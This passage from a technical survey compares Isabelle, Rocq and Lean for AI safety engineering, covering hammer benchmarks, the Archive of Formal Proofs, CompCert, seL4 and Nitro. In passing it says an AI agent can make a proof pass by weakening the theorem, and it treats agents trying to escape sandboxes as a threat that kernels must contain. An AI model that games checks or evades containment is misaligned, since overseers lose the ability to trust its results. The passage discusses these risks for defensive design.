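From then on, Isabelle can check the proof without any external prover. Paulson's *Three Years of Experience with Sledgehammer* says that the tool's output "cannot be trusted, but it does not need to be trusted." A bug in Vampire can waste the user's time, but it can't get a false theorem into Isabelle.

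The early versions relied heavily on this safeguard. Their translation left out type information to keep the problems small, so the provers sometimes "proved" things that made no sense in Isabelle. Paulson (2022), in *Sledgehammer*, calls his prototype "a mess", partly for this reason. A group in Munich later replaced the prototype, using translations that are both compact and sound. Isabelle can also fail to rebuild a valid proof. In 2010, Metis failed on about 10% of the proofs that the external provers found within two minutes, mostly because it ran out of time. Sledgehammer now also suggests other Isabelle tactics when they work.

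### How often it works

Böhme and Nipkow took seven Isabelle files written without Sledgehammer and ran it on all 1,240 goals in them. With three provers and five seconds each, Sledgehammer produced a working Isabelle proof for 44% of the goals. The rate ranged from 15% for a file on the fast Fourier transform to 58% for the fundamental theorem of algebra. It was 28% for Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting, the closest of the seven to safety theory.

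Many of those successes saved no work, because Isabelle's standard tactics, such as `auto`, could already prove the goals in one step. These tactics could prove 53% of all the goals and 64% of those the external provers solved. Excluding such goals, Böhme and Nipkow estimate that Sledgehammer proved about 34% of the remainder, which needed some thought. The updated version of *Three Years of Experience with Sledgehammer* puts the figure at 38%.

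Desharnais and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 17 provers and 100 goals from each of 50 randomly chosen AFP entries. The best prover in the standard configuration solved 56% in 30 seconds. All provers in all configurations together solved 70%, and a well-chosen set of 16 configurations did nearly as well. cvc5 found half of its proofs within 0.3 seconds. However, they didn't rebuild the proofs in Isabelle, so the 70% isn't comparable with the 44% from 2010. They also didn't separate out the easy goals. On the other hand, they used MePo throughout, and the machine-learning filters do better.

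*IsaMini* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent test in which a language model outlined each proof and an improved Sledgehammer filled in the steps. On a benchmark of about 3,000 goals drawn at random from the AFP, the two together proved 69.1% in one attempt and 79.2% in eight.

All of these tests use finished developments, in which somebody has already found the right definitions and stated the lemmas in a convenient order. The survey *QED at Large* (2020) warns that the rates don't carry over to projects in progress, where people keep reformulating their goals. A researcher who is still working out a theory of oversight will often send Sledgehammer a statement that is false or lacks a hypothesis. The provers then usually time out, and the user learns little. Isabelle has separate tools, Quickcheck and Nitpick, that search for counterexamples and are worth running first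 on a new conjecture. For example, forgetting the assumption 0 < *c* makes the penalty inequality false at *c* = 0.

Sledgehammer is also poor at induction. It would be unlikely to prove the spending-limit theorem `never_over` outright, but it can handle the separate cases once the user has chosen the induction. Experienced users work with it this way. *A Verified SAT Solver Framework with Learn, Forget, Restart, and Incrementality* describes a team calling it dozens of times a day. Once, when they needed a basic fact about the sizes of multisets (sets that allow repeated elements) that wasn't in the library, Sledgehammer found a proof from ten library lemmas within 30 seconds.

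### Why hammers are harder to build for Rocq and Lean

Most external provers use first-order logic or a simple higher-order logic, in which a type can't depend on a value. Isabelle/HOL's types can't either, so Sledgehammer's translation is fairly direct. Rocq and Lean allow types such as "vector of length *n*", which have no counterpart in those logics, so a tool like Sledgehammer has to express them some other way.

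CoqHammer, the hammer for Rocq, translates Rocq's logic into untyped first-order logic. *Hammer for Coq* (Czajka and Kaliszyk, 2018) describes the translation, which uses a special predicate to record that a term has a given type. "*v* is a vector of length *n*" becomes one more formula for the prover to use. The translation covers nearly all of the language, but the formulas grow quickly. CoqHammer omits some details to keep them manageable, so the translation isn't fully sound. As in Isabelle, the proof assistant checks the rebuilt proof. The user replaces the call to the hammer with a tactic that doesn't depend on external provers or time limits, as *Concrete Semantics with Coq and CoqHammer* (2018) explains.

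Lean-auto, Lean's translator, follows Sledgehammer and uses monomorphization. Qian, Clune and colleagues (2025) observe in *Lean-auto* that many proofs don't use the full power of dependent types, even when the library's definitions do. For example, Lean's function for applying an operation to every element of a list works for all types. If a goal only applies it to lists of natural numbers, Lean-auto can treat that case as an ordinary function with a simple type. In a small experiment on Mathlib, this produced much shorter problems than an encoding like CoqHammer's. Monomorphization doesn't help when the goal depends on a type that actually varies with a value.

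Type classes also make translation harder. In Lean, the product in the penalty goal contains a hidden argument that specifies which multiplication is meant. The lemma *xy* = *yx* contains one too, but Lean may have derived it differently, from the fact that the real numbers form a commutative structure. Lean can unfold both arguments and check that they give the same multiplication. An external prover can't unfold Lean definitions, so it would treat them as two unrelated operations unless the translator equates them first.

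*Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (Zhu, Clune and colleagues, 2025) introduces LeanHammer, which combines Lean-auto with a neural network that selects lemmas. On 500 Mathlib theorems kept out of the training data, LeanHammer proved 30.1% in its standard setting and 33.3% counting a success in any of four settings. Given exactly the lemmas from the human proof, it proved 43.0%, so better lemma selection alone could add about ten percentage points. The remaining failures came partly from dependent types that Lean-auto couldn't translate and partly from goals that need induction or arithmetic.

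LeanHammer did worse on projects outside Mathlib, where a safety team would be working. It proved an average of 20.7% of theorems across six such projects, and none in one of them, a formalization of a hard analysis theorem by Carleson. The network still helped on these projects, since the average was 14.9% with no lemmas selected.

| Hammer | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sledgehammer | 1,240 goals from seven files, 2010 | 44% proved in Isabelle |
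| Sledgehammer's provers | 5,000 goals from the AFP, 2022 | 70% with all provers, not rebuilt in Isabelle |
| CoqHammer | Rocq's standard library, 2018 | 44.5% proved again |
| LeanHammer | 500 Mathlib theorems, 2025 | 33.3% in any of four settings |

The percentages aren't directly comparable because Sledgehammer's tests use individual goals, including steps in the middle of a proof, while LeanHammer's use whole theorems, which are harder on average. Zhu and colleagues still call Sledgehammer the most successful hammer in use, and they have no incentive to favor it because they developed LeanHammer. Their figures also predate `grind`, which now does some of the same routine work in Lean.

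### Isar and readable proofs

Most Isabelle users write proofs in Isar, a language in which the author states each intermediate claim and then gives a reason for it. Here is the spending-limit theorem again, with its proof:

```
theorem never_over: "spent ≤ limit ⟹ run limit spent costs ≤ limit"
proof (induction costs arbitrary: spent)
  case Nil
  then show ?case by simp
next
  case (Cons cost rest)
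  have "step limit spent cost ≤ limit"
    using Cons.prems by (simp add: step_def)
  then have "run limit (step limit spent cost) rest ≤ limit"
    by (rule Cons.IH)
  then show ?case by simp
qed
```

A reader can follow this proof without running Isabelle. The two `have` lines state the steps of the argument, and the words `arbitrary: spent` let the starting amount vary. A typical Rocq proof is a list of tactics, and the reader has to replay it to see what each tactic leaves to prove. Xu and colleagues place Lean between the two because its users can state intermediate claims but mix them with tactics.

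Isar and Sledgehammer work well together. The author writes a chain of claims, each a small step from the one before, and uses Sledgehammer to find a proof of each. If a later version of Isabelle breaks one of the proofs, the file still states the claim, and the author can run Sledgehammer on it again.

A readable proof shows where each assumption is used, though it doesn't make the theorem more certain, since the kernel checks messy and tidy proofs equally strictly. Suppose a theorem about an overseer assumes that the overseer is honest, but the proof never uses that assumption. Then either the theorem is stronger than its author thought or the formal definition of honesty constrains nothing. A reader can spot an unused assumption more easily in an Isar proof than in a list of tactics.

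Isar's closeness to English makes it harder for language models to write. The pairs `moreover`/`ultimately` and `also`/`finally` mean nearly the same thing in English, but in Isar `moreover`/`ultimately` collects facts, while `also`/`finally` chains equations or inequalities. Xu and colleagues cite a system in which 76% of the failed attempts to write Isar were syntax errors. They designed a smaller language to avoid such errors, and their program translated 85% of the AFP's proofs into it.

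### How the Archive of Formal Proofs works

Tobias Nipkow and Gerwin Klein founded the AFP in 2004. In 2025 it had 929 entries by 566 authors, with 300,000 lemmas and 5.3 million lines, according to *The Archive of Formal Proofs*, a talk by Eberl, one of the AFP's editors. Eberl expected it to pass 1,000 entries in 2026. Its 2025 line count is about twice that of Mathlib in October 2026, although a line of Isabelle doesn't correspond exactly to a line of Lean.

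An entry in the Archive of Formal Proofs is a separate development with its own authors, much like a journal article. One of the eight editors normally reviews it personally, which takes between a few days and several weeks. The editor checks that the entry formalizes what its authors say it does, isn't trivial and follows the style rules. The Archive's *Entry Submission* page bans proofs left as `sorry`. It also bans calls to `sledgehammer`, so authors must paste in the proof the tool found.

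This review is lighter than Mathlib's. Eberl says that the editors lack the time and expertise to guarantee that every entry formalizes what it claims to, and that nobody promises its approach is the best one. A safety team building on an entry should therefore read its definitions first. The licences are no obstacle, since nearly all entries use a permissive BSD-style licence and under 3% use the LGPL, which puts some conditions on redistribution.

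A major benefit of the AFP for a small team is maintenance. Authors formally agree to maintain their entries or name someone who will, but in practice, whoever changes Isabelle and breaks an entry has to repair it, usually within a week or two. The owner of a Lean library outside Mathlib has to do the repairs alone. Test servers rebuild nearly the whole archive after changes, which takes about 45 minutes on eight machines. Isabelle has a new release roughly every nine months, a matching version of the AFP follows within days, and old versions stay available.

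According to Eberl, Isabelle projects outside the AFP quickly stop working unless a company or a large research group maintains them, and Jeremy Avigad's formalization of the prime number theorem was lost in this way. Maintaining the AFP slows Isabelle's development, because a small change to the core libraries can break many entries at once.

Unlike Mathlib, the AFP keeps its entries separate. They share a foundation in the roughly 900,000 lines that come with Isabelle, including 176,000 on analysis, and entries that need real numbers or limits normally take them from there. Beyond this, entries duplicate a lot of material. An author who finds a general lemma missing tends to prove it inside an unrelated entry, and the next person either imports that whole entry or proves the lemma again. Eberl gives the example of multivariate polynomials, where the useful material is scattered over half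 a dozen entries about other subjects. Most entries have never served as the basis for another.

The archive's finances are weaker than Lean's. Nipkow and Paulson have retired. Nipkow's group in Munich, which runs the test servers, will soon be dissolved, and Isabelle's main engineer, Makarius Wenzel, has no institutional support. Eberl suggested a nonprofit, perhaps with money from companies that use Isabelle, but its form was still undecided in 2025. Releases have continued, with Isabelle2025-2 in January 2026 and the next planned for October, according to *All posts by Makarius*. The weak funding still matters for a team that expects to need its proofs in ten years, since the free repairs depend on those servers and a few people.

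### Entries that a safety researcher could use

General probability theory comes with Isabelle itself, along with measure theory and integration. The AFP adds more specialized material. The Archive of Formal Proofs lists these entries among many others:

| Subject | Entry | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential decisions | Verified Algorithms for Solving Markov Decision Processes | 2021 |
| Game theory | Nash Equilibria for Finite Games | 2026 |
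| Social choice | The Incompatibility of Fishburn-Strategyproofness and Pareto-Efficiency | 2018 |
| Social choice | The Incompatibility of Strategy-Proofness and Representation in Party-Approval Multi-Winner Elections | 2022 |
| Neural networks | The Sigmoid Function and the Universal Approximation Theorem | 2025 |
| Reasoning about knowledge | Automating Public Announcement Logic and the Wise Men Puzzle | 2021 |
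| Obligations | Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL | 2024 |
| Runtime monitoring | Formalization of a Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic | 2019 |
| Models of systems | Labeled Transition Systems | 2023 |

A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly in an uncertain environment. In each state the agent chooses an action, which determines the odds of the next state and the reward. The 2021 entry proves that algorithms for computing a good policy are correct, so a theorem about a simple reinforcement learner could start from the entry's definitions.

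The two entries on social choice are impossibility results about voting rules. They show that certain versions of strategy-proofness conflict with other properties people want, such as fair representation. A voting rule is strategy-proof if nobody can get a better outcome by misreporting their preferences. Anyone who proposes to combine many people's preferences into one objective for an AI system faces the same conflicts.

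The monitoring entry covers programs that watch a log of events and report violations of a rule such as "every payment over the limit has an approval from the previous hour". A monitor for an AI agent does something similar. The last row covers transition systems, which CSLib is now building for Lean.

These entries were not designed to fit together, so a researcher who needs both a decision process and a Nash equilibrium may find that one entry represents a strategy as a function and the other as a probability distribution, and then has to write the connection between the two definitions.

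### Paulson's case for Isabelle

In *Why not just use Lean?* (April 2026), Paulson makes the case for Isabelle. He concedes that if your colleagues use Lean and know it well, and the results you need are in Lean's libraries, then "of course you should use Lean." For people who are free to choose, he argues that Isabelle has the best automation, the most readable proofs, and no dependent types to confuse beginners.

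He warns readers not to believe that hammers are commonplace, because nothing else compares with Sledgehammer. The published tests mostly support him, although Lean has been catching up since 2025. He grants that Lean proofs could be nearly as readable as Isabelle's, since Lean also lets authors nest one structured proof inside another. The difference is largely habit. A safety team could make it a rule to write readable Lean, but most of the examples it learned from would be in another style.

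His argument about dependent types is weaker than it looks. He points out that Mathlib and the main Rocq libraries for mathematics discourage their use. If so, a Lean user who follows Mathlib's conventions avoids much of the trouble he describes. Some problems remain, such as universe levels (the numbering that stops a type from containing itself) and the time Lean takes to check whether two expressions are equal by definition. Dependent types also make it difficult to build a good hammer for Lean, which is probably a bigger problem for most users.

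Paulson's concession is reason enough for many safety projects to choose Lean. A team working on generalization bounds, or one whose collaborators already use Mathlib, will find more of what it needs there. The choice is more open for a team with no Lean users yet, or for one working on voting, decision processes or monitors, where the AFP already has more material.

### Language models and hammers

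Language models now write small proofs too, which could weaken the strongest part of Paulson's case. If a model can fill in the routine steps in Lean, a Lean user has less reason to want Sledgehammer.

In Rocq experiments up to mid-2026, language models and hammers proved more theorems together than either did alone. *Cobblestone* (2024) describes a system in which a language model splits a proof into parts and tries them separately. On one set of 100 theorems, the system proved 25% without CoqHammer and 48% with it. On another set, it proved 16% without and 38% with. CoqHammer alone proved 27% of the first set and 30% of the second, so at that time it did better than the model without a hammer.

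*Planning to Hammer* (Zhang, Di and colleagues, 2026) shows why language models and hammers are complementary. One example is a theorem that removing a certain kind of vertex from a graph leaves its maximum degree unchanged. CoqHammer can't prove this, because the proof needs a plan. GPT-5.2 wrote eight complete proofs, and Rocq rejected them all. All eight had the right plan, which was to show that the new maximum is at most the old one and at least the old one. But each relied on two to five lemmas that didn't exist, and seven misread `<=`, which in that project compared a different kind of number. Zhang and colleagues' system, Quarry, has the model propose intermediate lemmas, ranks them by how easy they look for CoqHammer to prove, and lets CoqHammer prove the resulting subgoals. It split the graph theorem into 12 subgoals and proved it.

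With ten minutes per theorem, Quarry proved 55%, 52% and 16% of the theorems in three benchmarks, 7 to 13 percentage points more than the best alternative. The 16% score shows that Quarry is far from reliable everywhere.

This evidence is quickly becoming outdated. GPT-5.2 is no longer a leading model, and in the graph example it had to write each proof in one attempt, without Rocq's error messages. An agent that can run the proof assistant would find out that a lemma didn't exist and could then prove it or look for another. AI agents have since written a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, whose hammer is new and much weaker than Isabelle's, so a team with access to the best models doesn't need Sledgehammer to finish large proofs.

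A hammer is still useful for other reasons. It runs on an ordinary computer, costs nothing per call and often finishes in under a second, so an agent can use it and concentrate on planning. Paulson finds that AI-written Isabelle proofs tend to be messy and that Sledgehammer makes them easy to tidy, because it can often replace a long passage with one line. A hammer is also easier to supervise than a model, because it receives a fixed goal and returns either a proof of that goal or nothing, whereas an agent with permission to edit the file can make a proof succeed by weakening the theorem.

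## What verified software does Rocq bring, and how do the others compare?

Rocq's most important verified program is CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that compiling a program doesn't change what it does. Other groups have used its definition of C to verify cryptographic code and operating systems. Isabelle's two largest systems are seL4, an operating system kernel, and the Nitro Isolation Engine, which isolates Amazon's cloud customers from one another. Both are closer to what an AI safety team might deploy than CompCert is. Lean started later, and its best results so far concern Rust code, access policies and random sampling.

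### From C to assembly in CompCert

Suppose a team writes the spending guard in C:

```
unsigned step(unsigned limit, unsigned spent, unsigned cost) {
  if (spent + cost <= limit) return spent + cost;
  return spent;
}
```

Engineers can prove theorems about a program's source code, but the processor runs the compiler's output. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, Leroy warns that a compiler bug can invalidate everything they have proved about the source. To address this, he wrote most of a compiler in Rocq and proved it correct there.

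The 2009 version of CompCert compiles Clight, a large subset of C, in 14 passes through eight intermediate languages. The table lists the main job of the translation into each language.

| Language | What the translation into it does |
|---|---|
| C#minor | Makes types explicit, so `<=` becomes a comparison of unsigned integers |
| Cminor | Takes local variables out of memory, unless the program uses their addresses |
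| CminorSel | Picks operations that the processor has |
| RTL | Turns each function into a graph of instructions with unlimited temporary variables |
| LTL | Gives each temporary variable a processor register or a slot on the stack |
| LTLin | Flattens the graph into a list of instructions with labels and jumps |
| Linear | Adds the moves between registers and stack that the allocation requires |
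| Mach | Lays out each function's part of the stack in memory |

The last pass expands Mach into assembly code for the PowerPC, a processor common in avionics. CompCert also optimizes the RTL form. For example, the guard's source adds `spent` and `cost` twice, and a pass that looks for repeated calculations can reduce this to one addition. Leroy calls the compiler technology unremarkable, since it comes from textbooks of the early 1990s. Only the number of intermediate languages is unusual. Many differ only slightly, because Leroy found separate languages easier to reason about than subsets of a few bigger ones.

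### The simulation proofs

Each language has a formal semantics, a set of rules for how a running program's state (the values of variables, the contents of memory and the current position in the code) changes at each step. For each pass, Leroy defined a relation between states of the original program and states of the translated program. He then wrote a simulation proof, which shows that whenever two states are related and the original program takes a step, the translated program can take steps that perform the same input and output and lead to a related state. By induction, the two programs perform the same input and output from start to finish. If every pass has such a proof, the whole chain preserves behaviour.

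Defining the relation takes most of the ingenuity. For register allocation, the pass from RTL to LTL, Leroy's relation requires a temporary variable to have the same value as its assigned register only while the variable is live, meaning that the program may still read its current value. Requiring this of every variable would be too strict, because registers are scarce and variables have to share them. For example, once the guard has computed `spent + cost`, it no longer needs `cost`, so the sum can overwrite the register that held it. With Leroy's relation, the rest of the proof was a routine check of each kind of instruction.

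Deciding which variables share a register is a graph-colouring problem, and the good heuristics for it are hard to verify. Leroy left CompCert's heuristic unverified and instead wrote a short checker in Rocq, which he proved correct. The checker tests whether variables in use at the same time have different registers. If the heuristic returns a bad answer, CompCert stops with an error. A safety team could use this design for AI-written components, since with a small verified checker it wouldn't have to trust whatever produced the answer.

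### What the theorem covers

The proofs for the passes combine into one theorem. Write S ⇓ B if program S, when it runs, has behaviour B. A behaviour consists of the program's inputs and outputs and how it ends: it may finish, run forever or "go wrong", for instance by reading outside an array. If CompCert compiles S to the assembly program C without reporting an error, then for every B that doesn't go wrong:

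S ⇓ B ⟹ C ⇓ B

Both languages are deterministic in this version, so B is C's only possible behavior. Anything proved about the source program's inputs and outputs therefore also holds for the assembly code.

This doesn't make the source correct, and the guard above has a serious bug. C's unsigned numbers typically wrap around at 2³². Suppose the limit is 100 cents and the agent has spent 50. If it asks to spend 4,294,967,286 more, the sum wraps around to 40, so the guard approves a purchase of almost $43 million and lowers the recorded spending by ten cents. CompCert preserves this behaviour. Even a proof of `never_over` for the C code would miss the bug, because the recorded amount stays within the limit when the agent's actual spending doesn't. Changing the test to `cost <= limit - spent` fixes the problem, provided `spent` starts within the limit.

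The theorem also doesn't cover programs that go wrong, so it gives no guarantee for C code with a buffer overflow. Nor does it cover timing, so a compiled program could still reveal a secret through its running time. In the 2009 version, unverified code parsed and simplified the C file, and the computer's ordinary assembler and linker produced the executable. According to *CompCert4Lean*, the theorem for version 3.17 still begins after parsing and ends before assembling and linking.

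Users also have to trust the formal definitions of C and assembly language, and the tools that turn CompCert's Rocq source into a running program. Leroy thinks the definitions are perhaps the most delicate part, and that a bug in Rocq is probably the smallest concern.

### Cost, testing and licence

The first version took 42,000 lines of Rocq and about three person-years. The compiler itself is 14% of those lines, definitions of the languages are 10%, and proofs are 76%, or more than five lines of proof for each line of compiler. On a small set of benchmarks, the compiled programs ran 12% slower on average than those from GCC, a standard free compiler, at its second optimization level.

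CompCert has grown a lot since then. *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) gives 50,000 lines and four person-years, and *Formal Verification of Compilers* (Hasp Project) gives about 100,000 lines and six person-years as of 2018. In version 3.17, the modules that correspond to the Lean port have 149,038 lines.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) tested whether CompCert's proof makes a practical difference. The researchers generated random C programs with their tool, Csmith, compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. A disagreement meant that at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently miscompiled something. CompCert's wrong-code bugs were in its unproved parts. After its developers fixed them, CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith found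 no wrong-code errors, in about six CPU-years of testing.

CompCert is free for noncommercial use, according to Wikipedia's *CompCert*. The company AbsInt sells commercial licences. A university group can use and extend the compiler for free, but an AI company would need to pay to build a production sandbox with it. Some of the files, including the formal definition of C, are also available under the LGPL, an open-source licence, so other verification tools can build on them without the noncommercial restriction.

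### Separation logic, and what Rocq's users have built with it

A team that compiles its guard with CompCert still needs a proof that the C source is right. Many verification tools for such code use separation logic, a logic for programs that modify memory. Its basic assertion, `p ↦ 50`, means that the code owns the memory cell at address `p` and that the cell contains 50. `P * Q` means that `P` and `Q` hold of two separate parts of memory. The central rule is that if running some code turns `P` into `Q`, it also turns `P * R` into `Q * R`, whatever `R` is. So an engineer can verify the guard by looking only at the cell with the spending total, without separately proving that the guard doesn't overwrite the agent's log or anything else in memory.

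The Verified Software Toolchain, from Andrew Appel's group at Princeton, applies separation logic to C. A user writes a specification for each function and proves in Rocq, using tactics, that the function meets it. A good specification for the guard is that it returns the true sum if that is within the limit, and `spent` otherwise. The proof would fail on the version above because of the wraparound. The toolchain uses CompCert's definition of C, so its theorems combine with CompCert's and apply to the assembly code. In 2015 Appel used the toolchain to prove that OpenSSL's C code for SHA-256, a way of fingerprinting data, computes the function defined in the official standard. *CompCert4Lean* notes that CompCert's definitions also underlie a static analyser and verified operating-system kernels.

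Iris is a separation logic framework in Rocq for concurrent programs. Suppose an agent has spent 60 cents of its 100-cent limit, and two threads each try to spend 30 more. Both compute a new total of 90 and approve the purchase, so the agent ends up spending 120. The usual remedy is a lock that only one thread can hold at a time. In Iris, the engineer attaches an invariant to the lock, such as "the counter equals the sum of all approved purchases and is at most the limit". A thread that takes the lock gets exclusive access to the counter. The proof can assume the invariant holds at that point, and must show that the thread restores it before releasing the lock.

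Iris works for many programming languages. The RustBelt project used it in 2018 to prove that a core version of Rust's type system guarantees memory safety, even when programs use certain standard libraries containing `unsafe` code, which the Rust compiler can't check.

Fiat Cryptography, from MIT, generates code for the arithmetic modulo a prime that elliptic-curve cryptography needs. The user supplies that prime and some facts about the machine. A Rocq proof shows that the generator is correct, so nobody has to verify each output separately. Google's BoringSSL library, which Chrome uses, contains code from Fiat Cryptography. The proof covers the arithmetic but not the protocols that use it, and an ordinary C compiler usually compiles the generated code.

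CompCert itself is extracted from Rocq into OCaml for use. Extraction keeps the parts of a program that compute something and deletes the proofs. The Rocq spending guard would become almost the same function in OCaml, but by default its natural numbers would be chains of constructors, with 1,000 links for the number 1,000. Users can tell Rocq to use OCaml's machine integers instead, which are fast but wrap around, so the bug in the C version would return for very large numbers.

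CompCert's trusted base includes both extraction and the OCaml compiler. CertiCoq is meant to shrink that base by compiling Rocq programs to C or WebAssembly through a series of passes. A substantial portion of these passes have proofs. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes one such proof, which an AI system wrote.

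### Isabelle's seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, an operating system kernel that does very little itself and leaves jobs such as device drivers to ordinary programs. It controls which program can use which memory and which programs can communicate. A safety team could use it to put an AI agent and its monitor into separate compartments.

Klein (2009) describes the original proof, which connects three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification defines what each operation does. For instance, it lets the scheduler pick any thread that is ready to run. The executable specification defines how the kernel carries out those operations, using priority queues to choose the next thread. The third description is the C code. The main theorem is that the C code refines the abstract specification, which means the code can only do what the specification allows. The proof uses simulation, as CompCert's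 does, and matches each step of the C code with a step of the specification above it.

The model lets user programs change any memory they can access in any way, so the theorem holds even if a program tries to break the kernel. This is the right assumption for an AI agent that may try to escape. If the proof's assumptions hold, the theorem also implies that the kernel never crashes and that every call to it eventually returns.

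Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the seL4 kernel, verified 7,500 of its 8,700 lines of C. The proof has 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or about 27 for each verified line. It took about 20 person-years, including nine spent on general tools and libraries, while designing and writing the kernel took 2.2. CompCert's ratio is only about five to one, but the two aren't directly comparable because CompCert is a functional program in Rocq's own language, whereas seL4 is C code full of pointers and shared data structures. The group had to prove more than 150 invariants about those structures, which took most of the effort. Verifying the C code also exposed 144 bugs, in addition to 16 that users and developers had already found.

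Changing a kernel after it has been verified can take a lot of work. A new system call that batched existing ones took a day to write and less than a week to verify. Another feature changed under 5% of the code but broke assumptions throughout the proof, and repairing the proof took about a person-year. A safety team should therefore let a component's design settle before verifying it.

The 2009 theorem assumed that GCC compiled the kernel correctly. Heiser (2026) calls GCC "likely buggy" and adds that it may interpret ambiguous parts of C differently from the proof. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues) deals with this by proving that the kernel's binary code implements the C code. It also proves that the kernel enforces access control and limits the flow of information. Not every processor has the full set of proofs, but 64-bit Arm gained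 its confidentiality proof in 2026.

seL4's developers report that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. They have found defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, including the code that starts it up. seL4 (2026), the release notes for version 16, describes a fix for a possible crash in cache operations on 32-bit Arm. Cache management is one of the things the proofs take for granted.

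seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* gives the complete list. The proofs assume that about 340 lines of Arm assembly and 1,200 lines of boot code are correct, and that the hardware works. The confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing channels, so two programs might still communicate by slowing each other down.

Two further restrictions affect AI systems in particular. seL4's proofs assume that no device overwrites the kernel by accessing memory directly. AI accelerators access memory this way, so a team that runs a model on seL4 has to verify or trust the accelerator's driver. The multicore version of the kernel is also unverified, and nearly every server that runs AI has many cores.

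### Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine

The Nitro Isolation Engine runs on those larger machines. It is now standard on Amazon's cloud servers with Graviton5 processors, which have 192 cores. Its proof has grown from 260,000 lines to about 330,000.

Amazon made the proof feasible by splitting its hypervisor, the program that runs many virtual machines on one computer. The larger part still decides which virtual machines to create and when to run them, but it can't access a customer's memory. It has to send requests to the isolation engine, which checks each one. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* describes this as separating policy from mechanism. The same design suits an AI control system, where the software that decides what an agent should do next is complicated and changes often. A small program that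 checks every action before allowing it could stay simple enough to verify.

The engineers wrote the engine in μRust, a subset of Rust without features such as traits and dynamic dispatch, and defined the language's semantics in Isabelle. Each function has a contract in separation logic. The proof shows that if the precondition holds, the function terminates without a runtime error and the postcondition holds afterwards.

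Confidentiality needed a separate proof. The theorem is that if two machine states look the same to an observer before a step, they still look the same after it, apart from information that the design deliberately releases. For example, suppose two states differ only in another customer's secret, which is 0 in one and 1 in the other, and the observer isn't allowed to see it. A step that copied the secret into a public register would violate the theorem, because the observer could then tell the states apart.

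*Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) mentions that Amazon used Iris and Verus, a Rust verification tool, for the engine's locks and barriers. The best recent example of Isabelle in industry therefore relies partly on Rocq, through Iris, for concurrency.

Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL* says the company chose Isabelle for its balance of expressiveness, automation, readability and scale. Isabelle's configurable parser let the engineers write Rust-like code directly in their specifications. An ordinary laptop could check the proof in half an hour when it was 250,000 lines long, which is useful for a team that reruns its proofs after every code change.

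The proof doesn't yet cover the whole engine. In a 2026 conference talk, Chong, Dockins and colleagues list what has been verified: the main operations for managing virtual machines, guest power management and some error handling. PCI devices and virtual interrupts remain to be verified. AI accelerators usually connect through PCI, so the published results don't establish that customers who use them are isolated from each other. Saidi adds in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proofs assume the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct.

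Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs. It has already open-sourced AutoCorrode, the Isabelle library used for the proofs. AutoCorrode is more useful to most safety teams than the engine, because they can use it to verify their own low-level Rust code.

### Lean's later entry

Lean has no native equivalent of seL4, and the CompCert that it has is a recent port from Rocq. Its most useful tool for software is Aeneas, which translates Rust programs into Lean. Here is the guard in Rust:

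```
fn step(limit: u64, spent: &mut u64, cost: u64) {
    let total = *spent + cost;
    if total <= limit { *spent = total; }
}
```

The function changes `spent` in place. Rust's type system ensures that no other part of the program can use `spent` in the meantime, so Aeneas can treat the change as a new value that the function returns. The Lean version looks roughly like this:

```
def step (limit spent cost : U64) : Result U64 := do
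  let total ← spent + cost
  if total ≤ limit then ok total else ok spent
```

The Lean version of the program doesn't mention memory, so the user can reason about it like any other Lean function, without separation logic. It uses `Result` because the addition may overflow, which Aeneas treats as an error. Anyone who tries to prove that `step` always succeeds will therefore run into the bug that CompCert preserved. Ordinary release builds of Rust wrap around silently, as C does. Aeneas is designed for sequential, safe Rust, so an engineer still needs something like Iris for concurrent or `unsafe` code.

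Microsoft is rewriting parts of SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library, in Rust, and aims to prove with Aeneas that the Rust code computes exactly what the published standards prescribe. The work began with ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on keys that is meant to resist quantum computers. In July 2026, Microsoft Research described the verification of algorithms in production use, according to the Lean FRO.

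Amazon's Cedar is a language for access policies, such as "this agent may read customer records but not export them". Amazon's engineers modeled Cedar in Lean and proved that a request succeeds only if some policy permits it and none forbids it, so adding a careless permission can't override an existing ban. They also proved that policies that pass Cedar's validator don't cause certain kinds of errors when they run. These theorems are about the Lean model, but the production version is written in Rust. The engineers compare the two by running both on large numbers of random inputs. This is weaker than a proof about the Rust code, but it takes much less work and lets the developers keep optimizing the Rust code.

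SampCert is a Lean library for differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics so that nobody can learn much about any one person from them. The guarantee depends on the exact distribution of the noise, which is difficult to establish by testing. SampCert includes proofs that its sampling programs produce the intended distributions and that the methods built on them satisfy formal definitions of privacy. The proofs assume a source of truly random bits. Amazon uses the samplers in AWS Clean Rooms, a service for analysing data that several companies share. Lean suited this project particularly well because the proofs could use Mathlib's probability theory.

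Iris-Lean, in development since 2022, is a Lean port of Iris, a framework for proofs about programs. It doesn't verify any particular program, but if it matures, Lean users will be able to verify concurrent code without switching to Rocq.

### Which safety infrastructure each system can support now

| Component | Where to start | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on a single processor core | Isabelle, with seL4 | Devices and timing |
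| New isolation layer in low-level Rust | Isabelle, with AutoCorrode | The Rust compiler |
| Guard or cryptographic routine in C | Rocq, with the Verified Software Toolchain | Parsing, assembling and linking |
| Concurrent code or `unsafe` Rust | Rocq, with Iris | The match between the model and the actual code |
| Guard in sequential, safe Rust | Lean, with Aeneas | The translation and the Rust compiler |
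| Permissions for AI agents | Lean, with Cedar | The production code |

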